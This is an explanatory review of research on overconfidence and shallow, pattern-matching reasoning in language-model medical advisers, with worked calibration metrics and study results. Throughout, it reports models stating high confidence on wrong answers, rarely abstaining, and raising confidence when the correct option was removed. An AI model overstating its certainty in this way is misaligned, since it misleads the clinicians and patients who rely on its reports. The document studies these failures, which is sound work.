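# Overconfidence and Shallow Reasoning in AI Decision Support for Medicine and Management

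## What are overconfidence and shallow reasoning, and how are they measured?

A decision-support tool is software that gives advice, a prediction or a ranking to the person making a decision, such as a doctor or manager. Many of the newest tools are language models, which are AI systems trained to predict the next piece of text and then tuned to answer questions. Researchers who test language models as advisers have repeatedly found two faults, overconfidence and shallow reasoning. A model is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence level. Its reasoning is shallow when it reaches an answer because a case resembles familiar ones, without seeking or weighing the evidence the case requires. A model can have one fault without the other, and they require different tests.

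Faustinella, Nguyen and Liaw (2025), in *The relevance of clinical skills in an era of large language models*, describe a 67-year-old man who came to their clinic after five months of abdominal pain, nausea, vomiting, back pain, weight loss and worsening fatigue. He had Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands. The disease darkens the skin in up to 95% of patients with the chronic form, but he apparently never mentioned the change, and clinicians at several clinics and emergency departments missed it. The researchers later asked ChatGPT for the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) of abdominal pain, nausea, vomiting, weakness and back pain. It listed Addison's disease last of eight conditions, after gastroenteritis, appendicitis, diabetic ketoacidosis and others. When they added "hyperpigmentation" (darkened skin) to the symptoms, Addison's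 disease came first.

Faustinella and colleagues conclude that such a tool is only as good as the information people give it. That seems right, though their query also left out the weight loss, the five months and the abnormal test results in the patient's record, and by their account ChatGPT returned a list without asking about any of them. It is hard to say whether that counts as shallow reasoning, because gastroenteritis may well be the more likely diagnosis for those five symptoms alone, and the researchers had asked for a list. It is also impossible to tell whether the model was overconfident, because it gave an ordered list without probabilities.

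### From risk scores to advice in prose

Older decision-support tools mostly answer one fixed question. A rule in a prescribing system raises an alert when a doctor orders two drugs that interact. A risk score uses a few values, such as age and blood pressure, to estimate the probability of a stroke. An image classifier labels a scan and gives a confidence for that label. *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification* (2020) presents a method meant to make that confidence match how often the label is right. Isabel Pro, a dedicated program that turns symptoms into a list of candidate diagnoses, comes closer to what ChatGPT does, and *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* compares the two. A risk score or classifier is narrow, but researchers know exactly what its number refers to and can compare it with what happened to the patients.

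A language model doesn't provide such a number by default. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* that its internal probabilities are for which word comes next. A high probability that the next word is "pneumonia" is not the same as a high probability that the patient has pneumonia. Doctors need the probability of the disease, because a 20% chance of pneumonia may call for very different action from a 90% chance.

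Doctors usually get a few paragraphs of text. OpenEvidence is an app that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. According to the Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?*, a New York Times story from June 2026, it summarizes the most likely diagnoses, then the ones most important not to miss, with links to research articles. In the story, two medical students and a resident on a night shift at Mount Sinai in New York consult the app within seconds of a patient arriving with puzzling symptoms. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) reports that OpenEvidence grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About half of their queries concerned clinical decisions, often outside the clinician's own specialty, where a mistake is harder to spot.

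Some doctors use both a specialised model and a general one. In Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), the physician Adam Rodman describes looking up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but taking a tricky case to a general model for a second opinion. Many general models are now reasoning models, language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for one. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave each model a multiple-choice medical question, then sent back the question and answer and asked it to rate the answer from 0 (definitely uncertain) to 100 (definitely certain). They divided the rating by 100 and treated it as a probability. Other researchers use the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer,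 or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. An advantage of self-reported scores is that doctors can read them without access to the model's internals. However, Boie and colleagues acknowledge that models may use the 0–100 scale differently, so part of the gap between two models may come from how they express certainty.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

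Suppose a model answers 100 diagnostic questions. It gives 95% confidence for 80 of its answers, of which 68 are right, and 70% confidence for the other 20, of which 12 are right.

Accuracy is the share of right answers, regardless of confidence. Here it is (68 + 12) / 100 = 80%. A doctor who knows only this figure expects one answer in five to be wrong but cannot tell which.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and observed accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. In the example, the model is right on 85% of the answers it gives at 95% confidence (68 of 80) and 60% of those it gives at 70% confidence (12 of 20). Accuracy is ten percentage points below stated confidence in both groups, so the model is overconfident at both levels. Its mean confidence is (80 × 95% + 20 × 70%) / 100 = 90%, and its overall accuracy is 80%.

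The expected calibration error (ECE) puts the mismatch into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *B*ₘ is one group or "bin", |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in it, and *acc* and *conf* are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. A standard source for the method is *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which cuts the confidence scale into bins of equal width; *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) walks through the procedure for beginners. The example needs only two bins:

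0.80 × |0.85 − 0.95| + 0.20 × |0.60 − 0.70| = 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, where the outcome *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

$$Brier = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

- 68 right answers at 95%: 68 × 0.05² = 0.17
- 12 wrong answers at 95%: 12 × 0.95² = 10.83
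- 12 right answers at 70%: 12 × 0.30² = 1.08
- 8 wrong answers at 70%: 8 × 0.70² = 3.92

The total is 16.00, and dividing by 100 gives 0.16. Twelve confident errors account for two thirds of the total. Because of the squaring, an error at 95% confidence adds almost twice as much to the total as an error at 70%.

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by their confidence. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

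$$AUROC = \frac{\text{pairs where the right answer has higher confidence} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, there are 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 68 × 8 = 544 of them. The two are tied in 68 × 12 + 12 × 8 = 912, and each tie counts as half, which adds 456. The wrong answer has the higher confidence in the remaining 144. The AUROC is therefore (544 + 456) / 1,600 = 0.625, slightly better than chance. Gao and colleagues found a lower mean AUROC, 0.51, when they tested whether two older open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, gave higher probabilities of disease to hospital patients who had the disease than to those who did not.

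In the four versions of the example below, the models give the same 100 answers, 80 of them right, and differ only in their confidence. Comparing them shows what each number does not measure.

| Confidence on the 80 answers / on the 20 | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 70% (the example) | 90% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.625 |
| 85% / 60% | 80% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.625 |
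| 75% / 50% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.625 |
| 80% / 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

The model at 75% and 50% is underconfident, yet it has the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC as the overconfident one. The ECE uses the absolute size of each gap and the Brier score squares it, so neither shows the direction of the error. Only a comparison of mean confidence with accuracy shows it. Boie and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into "confidently wrong" recommendations in at least one decision in ten. The underconfident model has that ECE, but its confidence never exceeds 75%. The overconfident model does make 12 errors at 95% confidence, where 4 would be expected.

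The model that gives every answer 80% confidence has a perfect ECE, but its confidences are useless for deciding which answers to check. The AUROC reveals this problem. However, it depends only on the order of the confidences, so lowering all of the example model's confidences by twenty points leaves its AUROC at 0.625. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, which makes it a fair overall measure. But it doesn't separate the two, so the example model and the one that always states 80% both score 0.16, for different reasons.

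The ECE also depends on choices that readers of a published figure rarely see. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) criticizes the ECE because users must pick the bins and because one wildly wrong prediction may barely change the result. In a wide bin, overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* describes the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin instead of the average gap. When results from different specialties are pooled, a good overall ECE can also hide a bad one in a single specialty. Boie and colleagues found large differences between specialties.

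The same arithmetic applies outside medicine. A company that asks a model for the probability that a product will meet its sales target can score the forecasts if it records them and waits for the results.

### A right answer and a sound process

*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (Super, Bawa and Asan, 2026) includes a Dutch general practitioner's account of a 60-year-old woman so ill that he was sure he would send her to hospital, though he didn't know what was wrong. With her consent, he put the case to a language model, which named a rare systemic disease. He then looked it up in his guidebook, and the model was right. Any test that counts right answers would mark the model correct, but the case doesn't show whether it connected her particular findings to the disease or matched a striking cluster of words to a textbook passage. The distinction made no difference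 for this woman, but it would matter a great deal for a later patient with the same striking symptoms and one finding that rules the disease out.

A sound process is one that would have led to a different answer if the evidence had differed in a way that mattered. Counting right answers cannot show that a process is sound, particularly when the questions are vignettes, the short written cases that researchers use to test diagnosis or decisions. Whoever writes a vignette has usually already picked out the relevant findings. To detect shallow reasoning, researchers have to change the evidence and check whether the answer changes as it should.

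Researchers can test for shallow reasoning by taking an exam question that may have been in the model's training data and changing the detail that determines the answer. If the model still gives the old answer, it probably repeated the answer to the original question without accounting for the change. A drop in accuracy across many altered questions is weaker evidence of shallow reasoning, because the new versions may simply be harder or badly worded. Giving them to doctors as well helps to separate these explanations.

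Evaluators can withhold a decisive finding to see whether an adviser asks for it, declines to conclude, or at least becomes less sure, as a careful one would. Settling on a conclusion before gathering the available evidence is called premature closure. In The Washington Post's *Doctor warns ChatGPT's medical advice swings from 'perfect 10' to 'scary'*, Robert Wachter, a doctor who graded ChatGPT's medical advice, gave 6 out of 10 to a reply about a friend's alarming symptoms. The reply was full of information, but ChatGPT had never asked the questions a doctor would need answered to judge how urgent the situation was, an omission that counting correct statements would not have detected.

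Researchers can also add evidence in stages, so that an answer that seemed likely at first becomes less plausible as results come in. Anchoring means staying too close to a first judgement when later evidence should change it. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a staged study at Mass General Brigham, in which researchers gave 21 models 29 standardised cases piece by piece and had evaluators score the output at each stage.

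Premature closure and anchoring are human failings too, and a model can sometimes correct them. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* presents a scenario in which a hospital doctor and a colleague query a model and get a diagnosis nobody had considered, lung damage from the cancer drug paclitaxel. Treatment for it works. Under the framework, the doctors then ask themselves why they missed the diagnosis, and premature closure is one possible reason.

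A model can write a plausible explanation for an answer it reached some other way, so reading the explanation does not reliably show how the model reasoned, even though it looks easier than any of these tests. Gao and colleagues, citing earlier experiments on step-by-step explanations, note that a model's output does not always reflect its underlying knowledge or reasoning. The same caution applies to the intermediate steps of a reasoning model. An explanation is still useful because it contains claims that a doctor can check. If it misreports a blood result, the doctor has good reason to distrust the conclusion, but finding no errors is much weaker evidence that the conclusion is right.

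### When a shallow answer comes with certainty

When a model reports low confidence, the reader has a reason to check its answer. Suppose a hospital uses the model from the 100-answer example and sends every answer below 80% confidence to a senior doctor. This is a form of abstention, in which a system declines to answer or refers the case to a person when its confidence is too low. The rule refers 20 answers, of which 8 are wrong and 12 are correct. The other 12 errors were given at 95% confidence, so the rule misses them. If all 20 errors had been among the answers at 70%, the same rule would have caught them all with the same number of referrals. Raising the threshold above 95% would also catch every error, but only by referring all 100 cases.

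When information is missing, a model's stated confidence can become useless for filtering out errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* tested models on breast cancer tissue and included a condition with information masked. In that condition, accuracy fell to about 50%, near chance, while mean stated confidence was 67.6 out of 100, some 17 points too high. Confidence was no higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so no threshold would have helped a pathologist find the errors.

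*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* gives an invented case in which overconfidence and shallow reasoning together harm a patient. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department types in the symptoms of someone with atypical chest pain and subtle changes on the heart tracing. The model ranks muscle pain and anxiety highest because they are common in its training data, and gives too little weight to rarer, dangerous causes. The doctor anchors on that ranking and delays the blood test for heart damage, so the heart attack is diagnosed late. If the model had added a plain warning that only the blood test could exclude a heart attack, its ranking would have been just as shallow but probably much less harmful.

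The junior doctor's mistake is an instance of automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice without checking it closely enough to find the error. Experiments have measured the effect, and doctors notice it in themselves. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 German trainees for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. One said that because the answers are so elaborate, one tends to rely on them and question them less. Another said that noticing a wrong answer takes some prior knowledge. Interviews cannot show how large the effect is. According to a secondhand report in MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him*, an early-stage study from 2026 found that AI advice made people more confident and less willing to acknowledge uncertainty, particularly when the advice was wrong.

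Researchers therefore also study the human-AI team, judging the joint decision of a person and an AI system as one result. Boie and colleagues hypothesize that a model that accurately flags its own uncertainty may serve doctors better than a more accurate one that is confidently wrong. An experiment in which stated uncertainty reduced people's overreliance supports this indirectly. In the 100-answer example, for instance, a model with 75% accuracy would leave the hospital with no errors if all 25 of its errors fell below the referral threshold, compared with 12 for the model with 80% accuracy. This assumes that the senior doctor gets every referred case right and is not swayed by the answer already on the screen.

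## Does the confidence of medical AI match its accuracy?

On medical exam questions, the best-calibrated models of 2025 state confidence that differs from their accuracy by about six percentage points on average. For many older and smaller models, the gap is 20 to 50 points. Most of the models in these studies are also almost as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, which a small average gap can hide.

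Boie and colleagues took their questions from MedMCQA, a public collection of more than 194,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They picked 100 at random from each of 20 specialties, so each of the six models answered 2,000. They told each model that it was an experienced physician and asked it to explain its answer before rating its confidence. The table shows their results, with the share of wrong answers added.

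| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.6% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.127 |

If a model gave every answer 100% confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) would equal its error rate. Gemini 2.5 did barely better, with an ECE of 0.094 and an error rate of 9.6%. Boie and colleagues describe it as overconfident, and if overconfidence accounts for all of its ECE, its mean confidence must have been close to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECE of about half its error rate, so its confidence ratings probably did vary in response to something.

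Boie and colleagues also suggest that smaller models lose calibration faster than they lose accuracy, but their figures support this only in part. From GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, accuracy falls by 2.5 points and the ECE rises by almost half, but from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano, accuracy falls by another 4 points and the ECE hardly changes.

The ECE varied more between specialties than between models. Averaged over the six models, it was 0.041 for "Skin" and 0.141 for "Social and Preventive Medicine". Boie and colleagues suggest that dermatology may be common in the training data and its questions may have clear answers, while preventive medicine may depend more on context and have more debatable answers. They did not test these explanations or control for how hard the questions were.

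A simpler explanation is that the models were most accurate on "Skin" and least accurate on "Social and Preventive Medicine". Even if a model stated 95% confidence in every specialty, its gap would be 4 points where it was right 91% of the time and 14 points where it was right 81% of the time.

The threefold figure is also less precise than it looks. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance inflates the ECE, because random deviations in either direction count as error. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would show an ECE of about 0.02 if all 100 answers fell in one bin, and about 0.05 if they fell evenly into four. The 0.041 for "Skin" could therefore be mostly noise. The 0.141 for preventive medicine is harder to attribute to chance, particularly as the models were consistently overconfident in that specialty. Doctors have good reason to discount a model's certainty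 more for questions about preventive medicine than for questions about dermatology.

### Nearly the same confidence, right or wrong

*Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) tested 48 models on 300 questions from a self-assessment exam for specialists. The exam is behind a paywall, so its questions are less likely to be in the models' training data. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 10.

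Accuracy ranged from about 30% for some small Llama models to 82% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Mean confidence ranged only from 8.0 to 9.6. In other words, the weakest models were about as sure of themselves as the strongest. The three sizes of Llama 3.1 show this well:

| Llama 3.1 version | Accuracy | Mean confidence (0–10) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 43% | 8.7 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
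| 70 billion parameters | 58% | 8.5 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 405 billion parameters | 64% | 8.5 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

The largest version has less than half the ECE of the smallest, almost entirely because it is right more often. Naderi and colleagues likewise say of their results as a whole that better calibration may come from rising accuracy rather than lower confidence. A model whose ECE improves in this way will be just as overconfident as before on questions that are hard for it. When Naderi and colleagues sorted the questions by how many human test-takers had answered them correctly, the models' accuracy fell on the harder ones while their confidence stayed roughly flat.

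The highest AUROC of any model was 0.626, for o1-mini, and GPT-4o reached 0.604, only slightly better than chance. Only five of the models had a better Brier score than the 0.25 they would have got by giving 50% confidence to every answer.

Two features of the experiment may have made the models look worse. Naderi and colleagues told the models to answer as experts, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged overconfidence. They also gave the models only the text of the questions, though 138 of the 300 came with images. The missing images probably lowered accuracy, but a model that detected a missing image also had good reason to report lower confidence.

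*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' confidence on right and wrong answers to 1,965 licensing-exam questions from five specialties. The set contained 655 original questions plus two GPT-4 rewordings of each, so the amount of independent evidence is closer to 655 questions. Each model had to split 100% confidence between the four options.

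Omar and colleagues report that the models were only 0.6 to 5.4 points more confident when right than when wrong. In their detailed results, however, the difference was 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B, and four models, including GPT-3.5, were slightly more confident when wrong. These discrepancies don't change their conclusion. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 64% when it was right and 59% when it was wrong, but typically varied by about 15 points from one answer to the next. If its confidence followed a bell curve, this would give an AUROC of about 0.60, almost exactly what Naderi and colleagues measured for the same model with different questions.

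The two studies differ on whether GPT-4o is overconfident. It was right about 74% of the time in both, but its mean confidence was 8.86 out of 10 in Naderi and colleagues' experiment, about 15 percentage points above its accuracy, and 63% in Omar and colleagues', about 11 points below. The likely reason is how the researchers asked for confidence. Dividing 100 points between four options tends to leave some for the alternatives, whereas rating one answer doesn't require considering the others. Average confidence therefore seems to depend heavily on the prompt's wording, but GPT-4o was weak at separating right answers from wrong ones with both prompts.

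According to Rajpurkar Lab's *LAB ACTIVITY*, Emma Chen and colleagues reported in September 2026 that language models rank patients by risk more accurately and give better-calibrated estimates when researchers ask for a full survival curve (the chance of being alive at each point in time) than when they ask for a single date.

### How many errors come with high confidence?

Boie and colleagues' claim that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong answer in ten fails for underconfident models, but for overconfident ones it is closer to the truth. The share of wrong answers can be split into two parts:

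$$1 - accuracy = (1 - confidence) + (confidence - accuracy)$$

A model is overconfident when its mean confidence over all answers is higher than its accuracy. Because mean confidence can't exceed 100%, a model that is overconfident by 10 percentage points must be wrong at least 10% of the time. But it doesn't necessarily make all those errors at high confidence.

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from MedMCQA and counted each model's confident errors, meaning wrong answers given with more than 80% confidence. GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.119 and made confident errors on 18.0% of questions, well above what Boie and colleagues' rule implies. GPT-4o-mini, in a version of the test with a strong warning about missing information, had an ECE of 0.176 and confident errors on 16.2%, slightly below what the rule implies. GPT-5, in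 a harder version, had an ECE of 0.600 and confident errors on only 18.6%. The rule is a decent rough guide for a model that gives nearly every answer with more than 80% confidence, but a bad one for a model that uses more of the scale, so it is better to count confident errors directly.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues mainly wanted to see how confidence changes when information is doubtful. In the first part of the experiment, they added a warning to each question. The warnings ranged from a mild note that some clinical details might be incomplete to a statement that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis, with an instruction to answer cautiously if uncertain. Mean confidence hardly changed, and they conclude that such warnings do not meaningfully help.

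That conclusion seems too strong. With the strongest warning, GPT-4o's confident errors fell from 18.0% to 13.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 24.8% to 16.2%, which would be a worthwhile reduction for one added sentence. GPT-5 made few confident errors with or without the warning, and the two small open models barely responded to it. The conclusion may also be unfair, because no clinical details were missing. A model that saw the case was complete would have been right to ignore the warning, so steady confidence here isn't clear evidence of a fault.

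In the second part, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Every other option was now wrong.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Mean confidence, original | Confident errors, original | Chose "insufficient", option removed | Mean confidence, option removed | Confident errors, option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
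| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 22.2% | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-4o chose the safe option of abstaining most often, but in fewer than four cases out of ten. GPT-5 abstained only half as often, but it made far fewer confident errors because its confidence dropped by 12 points. GPT-5 would therefore be safer than GPT-4o for a hospital that refers low-confidence answers to a doctor. The LLaMA figures are only approximate, because Tahermazandarani and colleagues report more confident errors than total errors for it, which is impossible.

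The test removes the correct option but keeps all the patient's details, so it doesn't quite match its description as a test of missing clinical information. Because the information is sufficient, a model that worked out the correct diagnosis would find neither the diagnosis nor a true statement about it on the list. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, avoid this problem by offering the option "I abstain" and presenting the choice as a decision with consequences for a patient. The models they tested still rarely abstained.

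The confidence figures are harder to excuse than the choice of option. LLaMA's mean confidence rose from 91% to 97% when the correct answer was removed, although the probabilities it assigned to its answer options averaged only 28%. Even a roughly calibrated model should be less confident in an option that it would have rejected if the correct answer had been available.

### Harder cases, written reports and images

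Each of these exam questions has one agreed answer, which is among the options unless researchers removed it. A doctor who consults a model has no such list. Real mistakes also vary in severity, but exam scoring would count a slightly wrong dose and a missed heart attack as one error each. The MedMCQA questions are public, so models may get some right because those questions were in their training data. Script concordance tests, in which the test-taker judges how far a new finding should shift a diagnosis, are closer to clinical work.

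Medical AI can be far less accurate outside exams. In *ClinEdge* (2026), experts graded seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, on 32 real patient cases that were difficult by design. The systems passed 47 of 224 attempts, or 21%, and the best system passed 8 of the 32 cases. Because of the cases' difficulty, 21% is not an estimate of everyday performance. But many systems state 90% confidence on exam questions, and if they did the same on these cases, their confidence would exceed their accuracy by about 70 percentage points on average.

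In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the more ordinary task of explaining a written radiology report to a patient. They used GPT-4o to write 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 reports from a Boston hospital. Three models answered each question twice, once with the report alone and once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance added, which gave 12,000 answers. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers. Radiologists checked a tenth of the grades, and their final consensus matched 90.5% of those they checked. They had read Gemini's explanations before settling disputed cases, so their consensus was not fully independent of its grades.

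Grok gave good answers 94.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93.8% and GPT-4o mini 83.9%. Grok rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on 69% of its answers, and the other two mostly rated theirs 9. On average, then, Grok and Claude were not badly calibrated. But the ratings barely predicted the quality of any particular answer, as the correlation between confidence and grade was at most 0.124. Among the answers GPT-4o mini rated 8 or higher, 16.1% were inadequate, the same share as among all its answers.

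Shin and colleagues put most weight on serious errors, those with clinically significant misinformation. By their counts for each model, 129 of 146 serious errors came with a rating of 8 or more (their abstract gives a total of 131 serious errors). A high share is to be expected because nearly all answers had such a rating, so it is more useful to compare serious errors with answers in general. About 97% of all Claude's answers had a rating of 8 or more, but only 16 of its 26 serious errors did. Sending every Claude answer rated below 8 to a radiologist would have caught the other 10 while referring only about 3% of answers. Claude's low ratings therefore seem to have been somewhat useful, even though its high ones were not. However, ten errors is a small number to base a rule on, and the same rule would have caught none of Grok's seven serious errors.

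The models did best on questions about terminology (98.1% good answers) and worst on questions about diagnostic confidence (82.3%). Adding the patient's details raised the odds of a poor answer by 11%, a small effect that was barely statistically significant. One answer to an 87-year-old mentioned a rib fracture that the report did not confirm, and gave the patient's age as a reason to suspect one.

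Some models that read medical images themselves give confidence scores that don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) examines two such models after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. One gave full confidence on 1,060 of 1,061 examples and the other on all 1,061. Training aimed at calibration can improve image models' confidence scores. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), it cut the ECE of a model that writes radiology reports from 0.310 to 0.034.

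RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, was run on 16 models, including some of the newest, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported accuracy on an earlier version of the test as 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. The new version has 200 cases, and models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 or answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a right answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models, at 758, although Gemini 3 Pro was right more often and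 came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone.

It is hard to read calibration from a score like this. With a maximum of 10 points per case, a model could reach about 758 by answering all 200 cases at full confidence and getting 69% right. It could also get there by answering 76 cases correctly and saying "I don't know" to the other 124. The scoring doesn't reward accurate confidence as such, either. If a model has a probability *p* of being right and stakes *s* points, its expected score is

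$$ps - (1-p)s = s(2p - 1)$$

The expected score is highest at the largest possible stake whenever the probability of a correct answer, *p*, is above 0.5. The best strategy is therefore to claim full confidence at 55% as well as at 95%, and to say "I don't know" below 50%. The index rewards recognizing whether an answer is more likely right than wrong. Several models apparently failed to do even this, since the research team told The Decoder that these models would have scored much better by abstaining more often.

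Open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and models trained specifically for medicine performed worst. Many answered nearly every case and were often wrong with medium to high confidence. Several open-weight and medical models also scored below zero in *DDX-TRACE* (2026), where models divide their confidence between four possible diagnoses for a set of images. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched confidence to correctness best in that test. Among the text models that Omar and colleagues tested, Llama OpenBio, a medical model, was right less often than the general Llama-3-70B (59% against 63%), but its stated confidence was much higher (78% against 57%). Hospitals should not assume that the confidence of a model labelled "medical" is any more reliable.

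## Do the models reason through a case or recognise a familiar pattern?

Language models often do worse on medical exam questions when researchers change the wording or the answer options without changing the medical content. This suggests that some of their right answers come from recognising familiar patterns. It is hard to say how many, because the largest drops in accuracy come from replacing the right answer with "none of the above", which makes questions harder for people too.

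Suppose the right answer to a question is to reassure the patient, and "Reassurance" is then removed from the options. A model that reasons from the patient's findings should still reach the same answer and reject the remaining options. A model that picks "Reassurance" because the word tends to follow similar descriptions will probably choose a wrong option instead. A fall in score is therefore a sign of shallow reasoning, provided the altered questions are no harder for someone who understands the cases.

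### Removing the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the right option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether the new option was correct and approved 68 questions. Six models answered all 68 in their original and altered forms, prompted to reason step by step. Only two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models.

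| Model | Right, original | Right, altered | Wrong, altered | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of original right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 11 | 8.8 | 10% |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 14 | 16.2 | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26 | 26.5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 28 | 33.8 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 35 | 36.8 | 43% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 39 | 38.2 | 47% |

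Bedi and colleagues call the falls of 9% to 38% "relative", but these are differences in percentage points. The relative falls, shown in the last column, range from 10% to 47%.

Some press coverage understates how many questions the models got wrong. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek got six of the 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26. Those figures are drops in the number of correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 got 11 wrong, GPT-4o 35 and Llama 39. The mistake seems to come from the paper, whose text describes the drops as questions that "were incorrect" and gives Claude's figure for GPT-4o. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* gives the correct drop for each model.

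The confidence intervals are also odd. Every bound is a multiple of 1/74, so Bedi and colleagues probably calculated them from a set of 74 questions. This matters little for the four models that lost 18 or more correct answers, because chance could not plausibly produce falls that large. It matters more for DeepSeek-R1, which had a net loss of six. In an exact version of the study's significance test, a net loss of six is significant at the 5% level only if the model gained no correct answers.

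### Is "none of the above" a fair test?

"None of the above" makes exams harder for people as well. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative* derives this mathematically and notes that virtually all published experiments agree. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer. In Bedi and colleagues' test, the two reasoning models' scores fell by less than this and the other four models' scores fell by more. The students answered different questions, and Bedi and colleagues did not test any doctors, so nobody knows how many points a doctor would lose on the same 68 questions.

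The students' results don't rule out that the models rely on recognition, because multiple-choice exams reward recognition in people too. A student who half remembers an answer may recognise it in a list, but can't do so once it is gone. The altered questions may therefore measure the same weakness in both. But few people would conclude from a 20-point drop that the students weren't reasoning at all, and the same drop doesn't justify that conclusion about a model.

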